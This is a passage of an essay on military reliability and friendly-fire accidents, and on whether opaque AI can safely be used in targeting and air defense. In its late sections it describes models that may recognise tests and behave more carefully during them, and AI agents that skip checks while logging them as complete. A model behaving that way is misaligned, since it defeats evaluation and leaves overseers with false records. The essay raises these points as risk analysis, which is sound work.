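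Supporters of automation can reply that people have limited attention, so plotting leaves them less for judgment. An article published by the Naval Submarine League makes the case from a submariner's point of view, arguing that plotting by hand wastes operators' time, needs extra people in a cramped room, and adds errors and delays. Yet the writer admired the paper plot because anybody with a little training could use it to work out where a contact was heading and see the tactical situation at the same time. He wanted an electronic display that kept this quality while a computer did the tedious work.

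Some evidence suggests that AI can improve judgment when people have time to use it. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors made decisions about patients' treatment. Those who had GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but they also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which a Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not have done.

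A more accurate system can reduce harm even if its users become less alert. If a model is wrong in one case out of 20 and its users catch half the errors, they will act on a wrong answer in 2.5 percent of cases. If a better model is wrong in one case out of 200 and its less watchful users catch only a tenth of the errors, they will act on a wrong answer in 0.45 percent of cases. This is a strong argument against giving people worse equipment to keep them in practice. The argument is weaker if an enemy learns to trigger the remaining errors deliberately, or if the model is much less accurate in combat than it was in testing.

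### Remedies that researchers have tried

Training can help if it includes the automation's failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make some of its rare mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned about them. They still did not check everything, and the study was too short to show whether the habit would survive months of correct advice.

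Another approach is to change when people see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 participants. Some had to make their own choice before the AI's recommendation appeared, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation to the recommendation did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A planning staff could easily have officers write down their own view before they consult the model, though this is much less practical during a missile attack.

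Designers can also improve the display. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, describe a prototype for Navy combat centers that supports two ways officers make decisions, by recognizing a familiar pattern and by constructing an explanation that fits the evidence. Such a display might have helped aboard the Vincennes, where operators had the correct altitude but no indication of its trend. Michailovs (2019), in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, examined submarine consoles that give operators all the information they need, so they no longer have to ask for it and wait. But too much information could distract them. And if people on a carrier no longer had to ask one another for information, there would be less conversation for others to overhear, and they catch mistakes by overhearing.

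Manual practice probably works best when it exercises the skill people are losing. The pilots in Casner's study kept their hand skills with little practice but struggled to keep track of where they were. For a combat center, that suggests regularly blanking the main display and having the crew reconstruct the situation from raw radar, voice reports and memory, as well as rehearsing the steps for switching to manual control.

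Armed forces could also measure whether crews still notice errors. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. An air-defense unit could do the same with false tracks and wrong labels, and see how its detection rate changes as crews grow used to a system. It would have to run these tests on a simulator or with its weapons disconnected, since NORAD's false alarm of 1979 began when test data got into a live display.

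## From peacetime to combat

Most of the evidence that military organizations can be highly reliable comes from peacetime. The Berkeley group never watched a carrier under attack, and the services generally leave combat losses out of their accident rates. A crew's safe habits might survive in war because the crew has practiced them so often, or might depend on conditions that war removes.

Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the trade-off between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime, when commanders must take certain risks to get units where they are needed. They were mainly concerned with peacetime, when they saw much less excuse for deploying a crew that had not finished training. But the wartime shift also limits how far their findings apply to combat, because the crews they studied could usually delay a flight if something looked wrong.

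The researchers added in a note that redundancy for combat differs in kind from redundancy for safety. The cross-checks on a flight deck are meant to catch mistakes, while a ship that expects battle damage needs spare equipment in separate places and officers who can take over if an explosion kills their superiors. The researchers thought that these combat backups often made ordinary work safer too. But if a ship can keep fighting after losing contact with its group, it can also make a mistake that the group has no chance to catch.

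Safeguards that usually fail separately in peacetime can fail together in combat, because an enemy can jam several radios at once or happen to attack while one watch is handing over to the next. A ship may also have to keep fighting with equipment that it would otherwise take back to port for repair. Its crew loses sleep and may have to work with forces it has hardly trained with.

### When waiting is dangerous

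Unlike a sailor on a flight deck, a captain who sees an unidentified object flying toward his ship cannot safely stop and check. If he waits, he may lose part of his crew, and if he shoots, he may kill pilots on his own side.

Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile, *H* the expected harm of holding fire if it is one, and *F* the harm of shooting if it is a friendly plane. Shooting does less harm on average when

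*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *H*)

If holding fire against a missile would be 19 times as bad as shooting down a friendly plane, the captain should shoot whenever the chance of a missile is above 5 percent. Just above that threshold, about 19 of every 20 shots would be at friendly planes.

Peacetime crews almost never face this choice, because *p* is close to zero. A force can therefore shoot down more friendly aircraft in war even if its people are just as careful as before. Information protects the pilots when it is good enough to move *p* far from the threshold, but combat tends to make information worse.

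### Drift over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* calls it the deadliest such incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected the Kurds, and the helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives.

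An Air Force radar plane was supposed to keep track of all the aircraft. Its controllers had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier that morning, but when the fighter pilots reported an unknown contact, a controller told them he saw nothing there. The fighter pilots queried the helicopters electronically and did not get the steady friendly reply they expected. The lead pilot then flew past to identify them by sight. He mistook the Black Hawks, which had extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, for Iraqi Hinds, a type of Soviet-made attack helicopter. His wingman gave an ambiguous answer that he understood as agreement. The fighters shot down both helicopters about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

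In his book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior who had been wounded by friendly fire, attributed the accident mainly to "practical drift", his term for the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure. The people who wrote the rules for the no-fly zone had to assume that every unit would depend closely on the others. But on most days the units hardly affected one another, so each adjusted the rules to suit its own work.

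| Written rule | What the helicopter crews did | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters check the zone for threats before anyone else enters. | They often went in first. | Their first stop was just inside the border, and early flights had caused no trouble. |
| Crews change to a different identification code inside the zone. | They kept the code for outside it. | They apparently did not know about the second code, and controllers had not corrected them. |
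| Aircraft inside the zone use its own radio frequency. | They stayed on the frequency for traffic outside. | Their radios did not work with the fighters' jam-resistant mode. |

These habits caused no accident for about three years. But each unit assumed the others were following the written rules. The fighter pilots thought they were the first to enter the zone that day and that any friendly aircraft there would give the right code. When the two groups met, the system suddenly became tightly coupled, and they had minutes to discover that they had been following different rules. Snook concluded that people had behaved much as anyone would expect.

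The Berkeley group had admired flight-deck crews for adapting the rules to real work, and the helicopter crews did the same. The difference is probably that people on a flight deck can see and hear each other adapting. The Army and Air Force units lived and worked apart, so nobody noticed that their habits had become incompatible.

Leveson, Allen and Storey attributed the same accident to inadequate control at every level, from the pilots to the commanders of the operation. This approach is more useful for prevention because it leads investigators to ask who should have checked whether units were still following the rules. Snook's account better explains why nobody thought a check was necessary. But it rests on one accident, and drift must also be common in units that never have an accident.

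The case also shows that peaceful operations can prepare people badly for combat. No enemy was jamming the radios that morning, and the helicopters were not attacking anyone. Over three quiet years, the units had developed habits that worked only when nobody had to decide whether to shoot.

### The Gettysburg shoots at its own side

The Truman strike group's 2024–2025 deployment is a better test, because its crews faced a real enemy and the Navy published four detailed investigations. The carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts entered the Red Sea in December 2024 to fight the Houthis, the Iranian-backed force in Yemen that was attacking merchant ships. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defense.

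Early on December 22, hours after the group's first strikes on Yemen, the Gettysburg's crew mistook fighters returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired at two of the jets. The two men in the first jet watched the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile missed the other jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). AP reported instead that the ship stopped that missile shortly before impact. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

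Preparation had been poor. The Navy cut ten planned days of joint training at sea to two because it was short of refueling ships. The Gettysburg then spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the rest of the strike group. Its officers did not help plan that night's strikes, and the sailors in its control room did not understand when the jets would come back. One strike group official, quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), said they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

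Several things then went wrong on the same night. The data link that shared aircraft positions was down for about three hours in the evening. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce its radar coverage. The radar plane overhead also had radar problems, and the control room was changing shifts. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

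The most damaging fault was in the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded query and checks for the right reply. It had been failing on and off for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know it was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Suppose an approaching object is 30 times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that working IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment gets a reply from 99 percent of friendly jets. If the object does not reply, the chance that it is a missile is about 77 percent. If the IFF is broken and gets no replies at all, the lack of a reply gives no information, so the chance is still about 3 percent. A crew that does not know its IFF is broken will be fairly sure the object is a missile when it is almost certainly a friendly jet.

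The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. It spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' Aegis systems, many of them in the software. This supports the engineers' view that a crew can inherit a hazard from people it never meets. The IFF problem was also a common-cause failure, since extra ships with the same fault would not have been much of a check.

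But people could have prevented the shootdown even with the broken equipment. Investigators found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time but did not give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for firmly challenging a colleague's mistake. The strike group staff got its first clear sign of trouble when its lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Then somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

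Most of that delay probably made no difference, because the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. The investigators still thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They blamed the captain most, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy removed him from command.

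High-reliability theorists could fairly say that the Gettysburg's crew and the rest of the group lacked the months of shared practice that made the flight deck work. Perrow's followers could reasonably point to how many separate faults had to coincide. Both explanations can be true here, since a crew with more practice might have noticed one or two of the faults in time.

### Three accidents aboard the Truman

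The other three incidents happened on the carrier itself. On February 12, 2025, the Truman was running late as it approached the Suez Canal at night. The officer navigating took it through crowded water at 19 knots. At that speed it needed almost a mile and a half to stop, and it hit a merchant ship. Sailors told investigators about a "just get it done" culture. An impact 100 feet farther forward would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep.

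Investigators found that the captain had left safe navigation to his subordinates, but that his late order to turn hard right probably saved lives. Rear Admiral Todd Whalen, who reviewed the investigation, called the captain's interview "a master class in ownership and accountability". The Navy had already relieved the captain of command. Other officers may well conclude that candor will not save their careers, even if it is admired.

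On April 28, a fighter rolled out of the hangar and into the Red Sea during a missile attack. Procedures called for closing the hangar doors, but the jet was in the way, so sailors unchained it to move it. The bridge crew did not tell them before beginning a sharp turn to avoid the missile. The brakes did not hold, and the deck was slippery because constant flying had kept the crew from scrubbing it every ten days, as required. Closing the doors and turning the ship were each sensible precautions, but together they led to the loss of the aircraft.

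U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) states that everyone had followed standard procedures. The procedures were evidently inadequate, and the Navy has since changed them so that crews keep a jet tied down during an evasive turn. The investigators also recommended that the sailor at the brakes lose his qualifications, although they could not be certain why the brakes had failed, since the jet had sunk.

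Eight days later, an arresting cable failed as another fighter landed, and the jet went over the side. Its two aviators ejected safely. A washer was missing from the machinery below the deck, so a large connecting pin worked its way out over at least 50 landings until it broke. Accounts differ on whether sailors had reassembled the gear wrongly that morning or the fault was days or weeks old. Either way, sailors missed the fault during inspections. The crew was too small, many of its members did not understand how the gear worked, and tired sailors had cut corners.

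This loss involved the same kind of equipment as the Berkeley group's best evidence of reliability. But that evidence was about people catching wrong settings by listening to the radio, and they could not have detected a missing washer that way. The cross-checks on the flight deck may have been as good in 2025 as they were in 1987, but they did not cover maintenance, which depended on a few tired people with little supervision.

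Rear Admiral Sean Bailey, who had commanded the strike group, wrote that people "at all levels of leadership were complicit" in letting the gear deteriorate. They might have had time to notice if the ship had been in port. Maintenance is probably among the first things to suffer in a long campaign, because skipping it helps today's operations and the damage only appears later.

### How much was the war to blame?

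Navy officials said repeatedly that all four incidents were preventable despite the pressure of combat. This conclusion gives some support to high-reliability theory, since it means better training, maintenance and communication should have prevented the incidents even in combat. But nearly any accident looks preventable in hindsight. The Navy also had a reason to prefer this conclusion, because an unpreventable accident would raise harder questions about the deployment itself.

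Some preventive measures were also beyond the crews' control. They could not build more refueling ships or fill the 18,000 vacant positions at sea that a senior official mentioned to reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Investigators compared the Truman's collision with two in 2017 that killed 17 sailors on Navy destroyers, after which the Navy had promised to deal with poor training and exhaustion. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, was unusually frank about his own part in the shootdown, writing that he had failed to assess the cumulative risk from the group's worn equipment and lack of practice.

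The collision happened in the Mediterranean, far from the Houthis, which is evidence against blaming everything on the enemy. The war still contributed indirectly, because the carrier was hurrying back to it. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) calls the campaign the Navy's most intense running sea battle since the Second World War.

The accident figures are of limited use. The Navy reported that the strike group flew more than 13,000 sorties and 25,000 hours on the deployment. Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S. Truman returns home* gives the same number of hours but 11,000 sorties. Three jets lost in 25,000 hours is a rate of 12 per 100,000 hours, compared with the Navy's ten-year average of about one Class A flight mishap per 100,000 hours. But that average excludes accidents like the one in the hangar, so it is fairer to count only the other two losses, a rate of eight.

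At the average rate, the chance of two or more flight mishaps in a deployment of this length is about one in 38. That figure overstates the evidence that combat was more dangerous, since people study the Truman because its deployment went so badly. Among 26 ordinary deployments, there would be about an even chance that at least one had two or more such mishaps by luck. A fair estimate would need to cover every carrier that fought in the Red Sea and include combat losses.

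### What went right

The same forces succeeded at most of what they tried to do. In the first 15 months of the Red Sea campaign, they shot down more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles. Several attacks came dangerously close, but none hit an American warship, according to Ziezulewicz's *What Red Sea Battles with the Houthis Have Taught the U.S. Navy*. The Navy fired more air-defense missiles in those months than in the previous 30 years, so few of the sailors could have had combat experience when they arrived. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the group also shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. The Truman was landing planes again within hours of the arresting cable failure in May, and nobody died in any of its four incidents.

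This is impressive, and judging the strike group only by its accidents would be misleading. It also suggests that peacetime training carries over to war fairly well for tasks that crews have rehearsed, such as tracking a missile and shooting it down. Recognizing a friendly jet when half the sensors are out of order is much harder to rehearse.

A rate of mistakes per engagement would be the best measure, but the published figures are not clear enough to calculate one. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) quotes an admiral as saying that ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 engagements. Because 220 and 160 add up to 380, the reported number of engagements may be the number of rounds fired. Officials told Janes that a single carrier group had 770 engagements in nine months, including some in which no weapons were fired, so the Navy uses "engagement" in more than one way.

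Missiles are easier to count. If the 220 ship-launched missiles include the Gettysburg's two, about one in 110 was aimed at a friendly aircraft. The Truman group lost one jet to friendly fire in 11,000 to 13,000 sorties, while Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft in about 20,500 sorties in 2003. Each rate is based on one or two events, so the difference between them means very little.

### Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

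The war between the United States and Iran began on February 28, 2026. On March 1, US time, the air defenses of Kuwait, a US partner, mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, reported that all six aviators survived. By September the Congressional Research Service was also listing the jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

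The cause is less certain. Three unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not confirm their account. If their account is right, the three losses probably came from one pilot's misunderstanding and should count as a single failure. Both types of plane carry IFF equipment, and according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), the biggest gap in the story is why this equipment did not prevent the shots.

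Three men who said they were Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying two old F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack a US base (Binnie 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). Iran has an obvious reason to broadcast such a story, but if enemy fighters really were nearby, the Kuwaiti pilot had much better grounds for expecting one. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* used the losses to warn about AI in air defense. Nothing in CENTCOM's statement points to AI, and a tired pilot with poor information about the airspace would be enough to explain the losses.

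On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile launches. Two days later, CENTCOM said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". He is in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it is still unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. A full investigation is under way.

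US officials at first treated the loss as a probable Iranian shootdown, though Iran denied responsibility and said another F-16 had fired the missile. *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026) notes that the initial assessment may have added to the pressure on President Trump to respond with force. A mistake that injures nobody can still be dangerous if a government blames its enemy before it knows what happened. Lee also reports that the Pentagon will replace the phrase "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which may make future cases harder to compare with old ones.

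Calculating a useful rate from these four aircraft requires knowing how often somebody on the American or Kuwaiti side had to decide whether an unidentified aircraft was friendly. Dividing by every sortie in the war would include thousands of flights that never came near a pilot or missile crew who might have fired on them. Armed forces rarely count the times when a crew correctly decided not to shoot.

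### What carriers learned from fire

The best evidence that a force can learn from wartime accidents comes from three fires during the Vietnam War. In October 1966, a sailor on the Oriskany accidentally lit a magnesium flare and threw it into a locker full of others, and the fire killed 44 men. The Forrestal disaster followed nine months later. In January 1969, during an exercise off Hawaii, exhaust from a unit used to start jet engines heated a rocket on the Enterprise until it exploded, and 28 men died. Crowding armed planes together on a carrier was therefore dangerous even outside combat.

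Practical drift contributed to the Forrestal fire. Safety rules required crews to wait until a plane was on the catapult before connecting a rocket's firing cable. To launch planes faster, officers aboard had agreed that crews could connect it earlier, relying on a safety pin to block any stray current. The pin was evidently not in place when the current came. Sailors who took over from the dead firefighters sprayed seawater and washed away foam that others had laid on the burning fuel.

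The Navy responded by giving bombs a heat-resistant coating, so that crews would have longer to put out a fire, and by fitting flight decks with systems that can cover them in foam. It also began to teach firefighting to everyone aboard, using film of the Forrestal fire. The Enterprise's crew put out its fire within hours, while the Forrestal's burned into the next morning. The two fires were too different for a strict comparison, but no flight-deck fire on an American carrier has since killed nearly as many people. The worst later case was in 1981, when a jet crashed on the deck of the Nimitz and 14 people died, some of them when a missile exploded after the fire seemed to be out.

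These reforms support the optimists, although it took more than one disaster to bring them about. But they dealt with an unchanging hazard. Burning fuel heats a bomb the same way every time, so a coating that works in a test will work on a ship. An enemy can change tactics after seeing what a defense does well, so a fix for the last mistake may not prevent the next one. Navy officers said in early 2025 that they could now adjust radars and revise tactics much faster than at the start of the Red Sea campaign. Yet the fleet had fought for more than a year, with over 30 ships taking part by the end, before the loss of one of its own jets led it to fix the fault in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

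## Which theory fits opaque military AI

Engineers eventually found the fault in the Gettysburg's identification equipment and corrected it across the fleet. An opaque AI model can make the same kind of mistake even if nobody can find a fault in it, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. The danger depends on what the model is used for. Armed forces use AI to draft memos and to shoot down missiles, and Perrow's theory predicts serious accidents in only some of this work.

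### Four uses on Perrow's grid

Office assistants are the most common use. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) promised all three million of its military and civilian personnel access to leading American models through a service called GenAI.mil. This work is complex in Perrow's sense, because nobody can list every way a language model might go wrong, but it is loosely coupled. An officer who gets a bad summary can reread the original and correct the summary the next day. The coupling tightens if the assistant can act without approval, for example by ordering parts or changing a maintenance record.

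Target-ranking aids such as Maven are also complex, but how tightly they are coupled depends on the target. A missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, while a warehouse will still be there next week. Dietterich gives a police example of the same difference. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the software also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91 percent of the total. Officers with time to check each alarm could still use it safely. An officer facing someone he believes to be armed would have no time to check an alarm from his body camera, even if the software were just as accurate.

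Automated air defense is tightly coupled because operators must respond before an incoming missile hits. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defense crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The crew failed to reach their commanders and fired anyway. Canada and Ukraine considered this account incomplete. If this account is right, an ordinary setup error caused the shootdown, but the crew had very little time to discover it.

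Groups of autonomous drones or software agents come closest to the systems Perrow feared. Each member reacts to the others, which creates combinations of actions that nobody has tested, and an error can spread through the group in seconds.

| Use | Unforeseen interactions | Time to correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | Likely | Usually hours or days |
| Target-ranking aids | Likely | Minutes for a launcher, days for a building |
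| Automated air defense | Fewer with fixed rules, more if an opaque model classifies the targets | Seconds or minutes |
| Groups of drones or agents | Very likely | Seconds, or none after drones lose contact |

Commanders can also create tight coupling where the task does not require it. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza. They also said a sample check had found Lavender wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

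Suppose a force finds 100 new targets a day. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check them all in 33 minutes. Spending an hour on each would take 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An army can easily assign 13 analysts, so if it spends only 20 seconds on each target, that is largely its own choice. High-reliability theory is most useful in this case, because better organization could give analysts more time for each target.

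### A computer that pulls up

Fast automation is not always dangerous. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the plane's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the plane is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive at more than 600 knots. His instructor was calling on him to recover when the plane's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s the system had saved at least ten pilots.

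The engineers gave the ground-collision avoidance system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground. They put avoiding the ground last because a false alarm could throw a pilot off course during an attack, and pilots who had many false alarms would switch the system off. The system therefore waits to act until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

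On Perrow's grid this system belongs with the dam, because it is tightly coupled but simple. The terrain is fixed, and no adversary is trying to disguise it. The computer has one maneuver to perform, and engineers can calculate whether it will work. Its success is strong evidence that computers can be trusted with decisions that people are too slow to make when the problem is this well understood, but much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted to decide whether an approaching object is a missile or a friendly jet.

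### A job that keeps changing

A flight-deck crew does much the same work every day, and the sea doesn't change in response to the crew's habits, but an enemy studies them. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes an American experiment in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Marines spent several days walking around so that engineers could train a system to detect approaching people. The engineers then challenged eight of the Marines to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

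Newer models would probably spot the box, but an enemy will keep looking for whatever the latest model misses, and can reuse a trick against every copy of that model until somebody notices.

Crews also have less chance to learn how a model behaves than how arresting gear behaves. The Department of War wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 recommendations a month, the model is wrong once in 200 cases, and a new version arrives every two months. Each version will give him about ten wrong recommendations, and he may not notice them all. That is too few to learn where the model tends to go wrong, and the next version may go wrong in different cases.

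Replacing a system frequently is still worthwhile if each version makes far fewer mistakes than the last. This is usually worthwhile for an office assistant. But if the system advises crews when to fire, the force also needs time to discover what kinds of mistakes remain, which the Navy's reactor program had because it changed slowly.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

If an arresting-gear crew uses the wrong setting, everyone may know within seconds. But if a model wrongly labels a house as a weapons store, there may be no sign of the mistake, because the strike destroys the evidence and the damage looks the same from above whichever the building was.

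In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), the law professor Scott Sullivan explains why this problem lasts. Military researchers traced about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, and found that people often saw what they expected to see. Secrecy then keeps outsiders from checking the records. No court will examine most target lists, whereas a judge will probably notice if a chatbot invents a court case.

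Some military mistakes are much easier to see than others. A failed interceptor lets a missile through, and an army that shoots down its own jet will have to explain it. Forces are therefore likely to learn much faster about AI errors that hurt their own people or lose a battle than about errors that kill civilians. Ukraine's drone units get quick feedback on whether a drone reached its target, but this feedback does not show whether they chose the right target.

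The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct problems. For a target-ranking aid, monitoring outcomes would mean checking a random sample of strikes, either by sending investigators or by reviewing later intelligence. Reviewing only strikes that drew complaints would miss most unreported errors.

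### Copies that agree

The listeners on a flight deck can catch one another's mistakes because they have different jobs and views. Ten copies of one AI model have the same training and may all misread the same image, so the tenth copy adds little protection, like the third check in the nuclear warning calculation.

Buying models from several companies helps less than it seems to. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues studied the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If a question has four possible answers and errors are random, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when from different companies, probably in part because developers train on much of the same data.

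The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports Pentagon agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. Having several suppliers protects the military if one withdraws or goes bankrupt, but it protects less well against mistakes that their models share. A radar track, a patrol report and an AI label would be a better set of checks than the outputs of three language models given the same photograph.

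Having AI agents check each other's work could also fail if the agents copy each other's shortcuts. If one agent marks a target as confirmed without looking at the second source, others that see its work accepted may start doing the same. Agents could drift from the written rules in minutes, whereas the helicopter crews Snook studied took years and were adapting to real conditions. The agents' records might still show every check as complete.

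### Who can stop it

A sailor can halt a launch by signaling to people who are watching for the signal, and an office worker can ignore a bad draft. Halting a group of drones is harder because jamming may block the order, and a drone designed to finish its attack without a radio link has to work without it.

Dietterich proposes giving some of this authority to the AI, which would monitor its human team for overconfidence, complacency and reduced attention, and be able to halt operations when it detected them. This could work well in planning, where a pause does little harm. In air defense, a mistaken halt could let a missile through, and an enemy might learn how to cause one. The system would also have to recognize poor judgment in its team when its own judgment might be at fault.

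Designers can choose what a system does when nobody gives an order. A drone that loses contact could return or crash somewhere harmless unless its operator had already approved a particular target. An AI agent could lose its permissions every few minutes unless a person renewed them. These limits loosen the coupling but slow the system somewhat. They also make stopping the default, so it does not depend on a tired operator noticing a problem in time.

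### Tests that a model can recognize

Operators who cannot examine how a model reasons have to rely on its past behavior, much of it observed in tests. But some recent models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, and a model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each.

Suppose a model handles 10,000 test cases without a dangerous error. By the 3/*n* rule, its true error rate is probably below 0.03 percent. But if it recognized 9,000 of the cases as tests and behaved more carefully in those, only the other 1,000 are good evidence of how it will behave in the field. The bound then rises to 0.3 percent. Testers usually do not know which cases the model recognized, so they cannot make this correction with any confidence.

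A model that recognizes a test will not necessarily behave badly outside one. The problem is most serious for language-model agents that plan their own actions. Simple image classifiers, which only label pictures, have no obvious way to change their behavior during a test. Aegis crews once had a similar advantage on test ranges, where they could tell that an attack was coming, but the Navy could at least identify the clues.

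A force can partly get around this by running a new model alongside the existing system in real operations, without letting the model act, and comparing the two. This is slower than a laboratory test, and it works only if the model cannot detect that its answers will not be used.

### American orders in 2026

US policy asks for both speed and careful testing, though it has been more specific about speed. The January 9 strategy tells officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully pursue what their makers and users intend. It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

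Hegseth put it more strongly in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said the department now treats barriers to AI development, including testing, as "operational risks" and promised to blow them up.

The strategy also requires officials to measure how quickly programs deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Mission effect could include errors, but the strategy does not require anyone to report an error rate. Usage is a poor measure of quality because a unit that accepts every recommendation will score at least as well as one that checks them. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding, so commanders have less reason to practice working without it.

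The presidential memorandum of June 5 is more balanced. It orders faster adoption and rapid access to the newest models, but it also requires rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to propose standard test methods. Under the memorandum, contracts or other measures must prevent companies from materially changing or disabling a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is mainly meant to stop a supplier from cutting off the military, but it could also help a force keep one version long enough to learn its weaknesses. The public text defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and repairing malfunctions, but never uses the term again, so it does little to fill the gap in reporting AI errors.

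The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

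Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth a week after the memorandum that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions within the existing policy, because people use "autonomous weapon" for very different systems. A rule written for a drone may be a poor fit for software that ranks targets, even if the software has more influence than the drone over who dies.

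Few people are available to do the testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, by about half, to 46 people. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer people to challenge the results independently. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that, according to GAO, the test organizations' modernization plans pointed to a need for new or revised policies.

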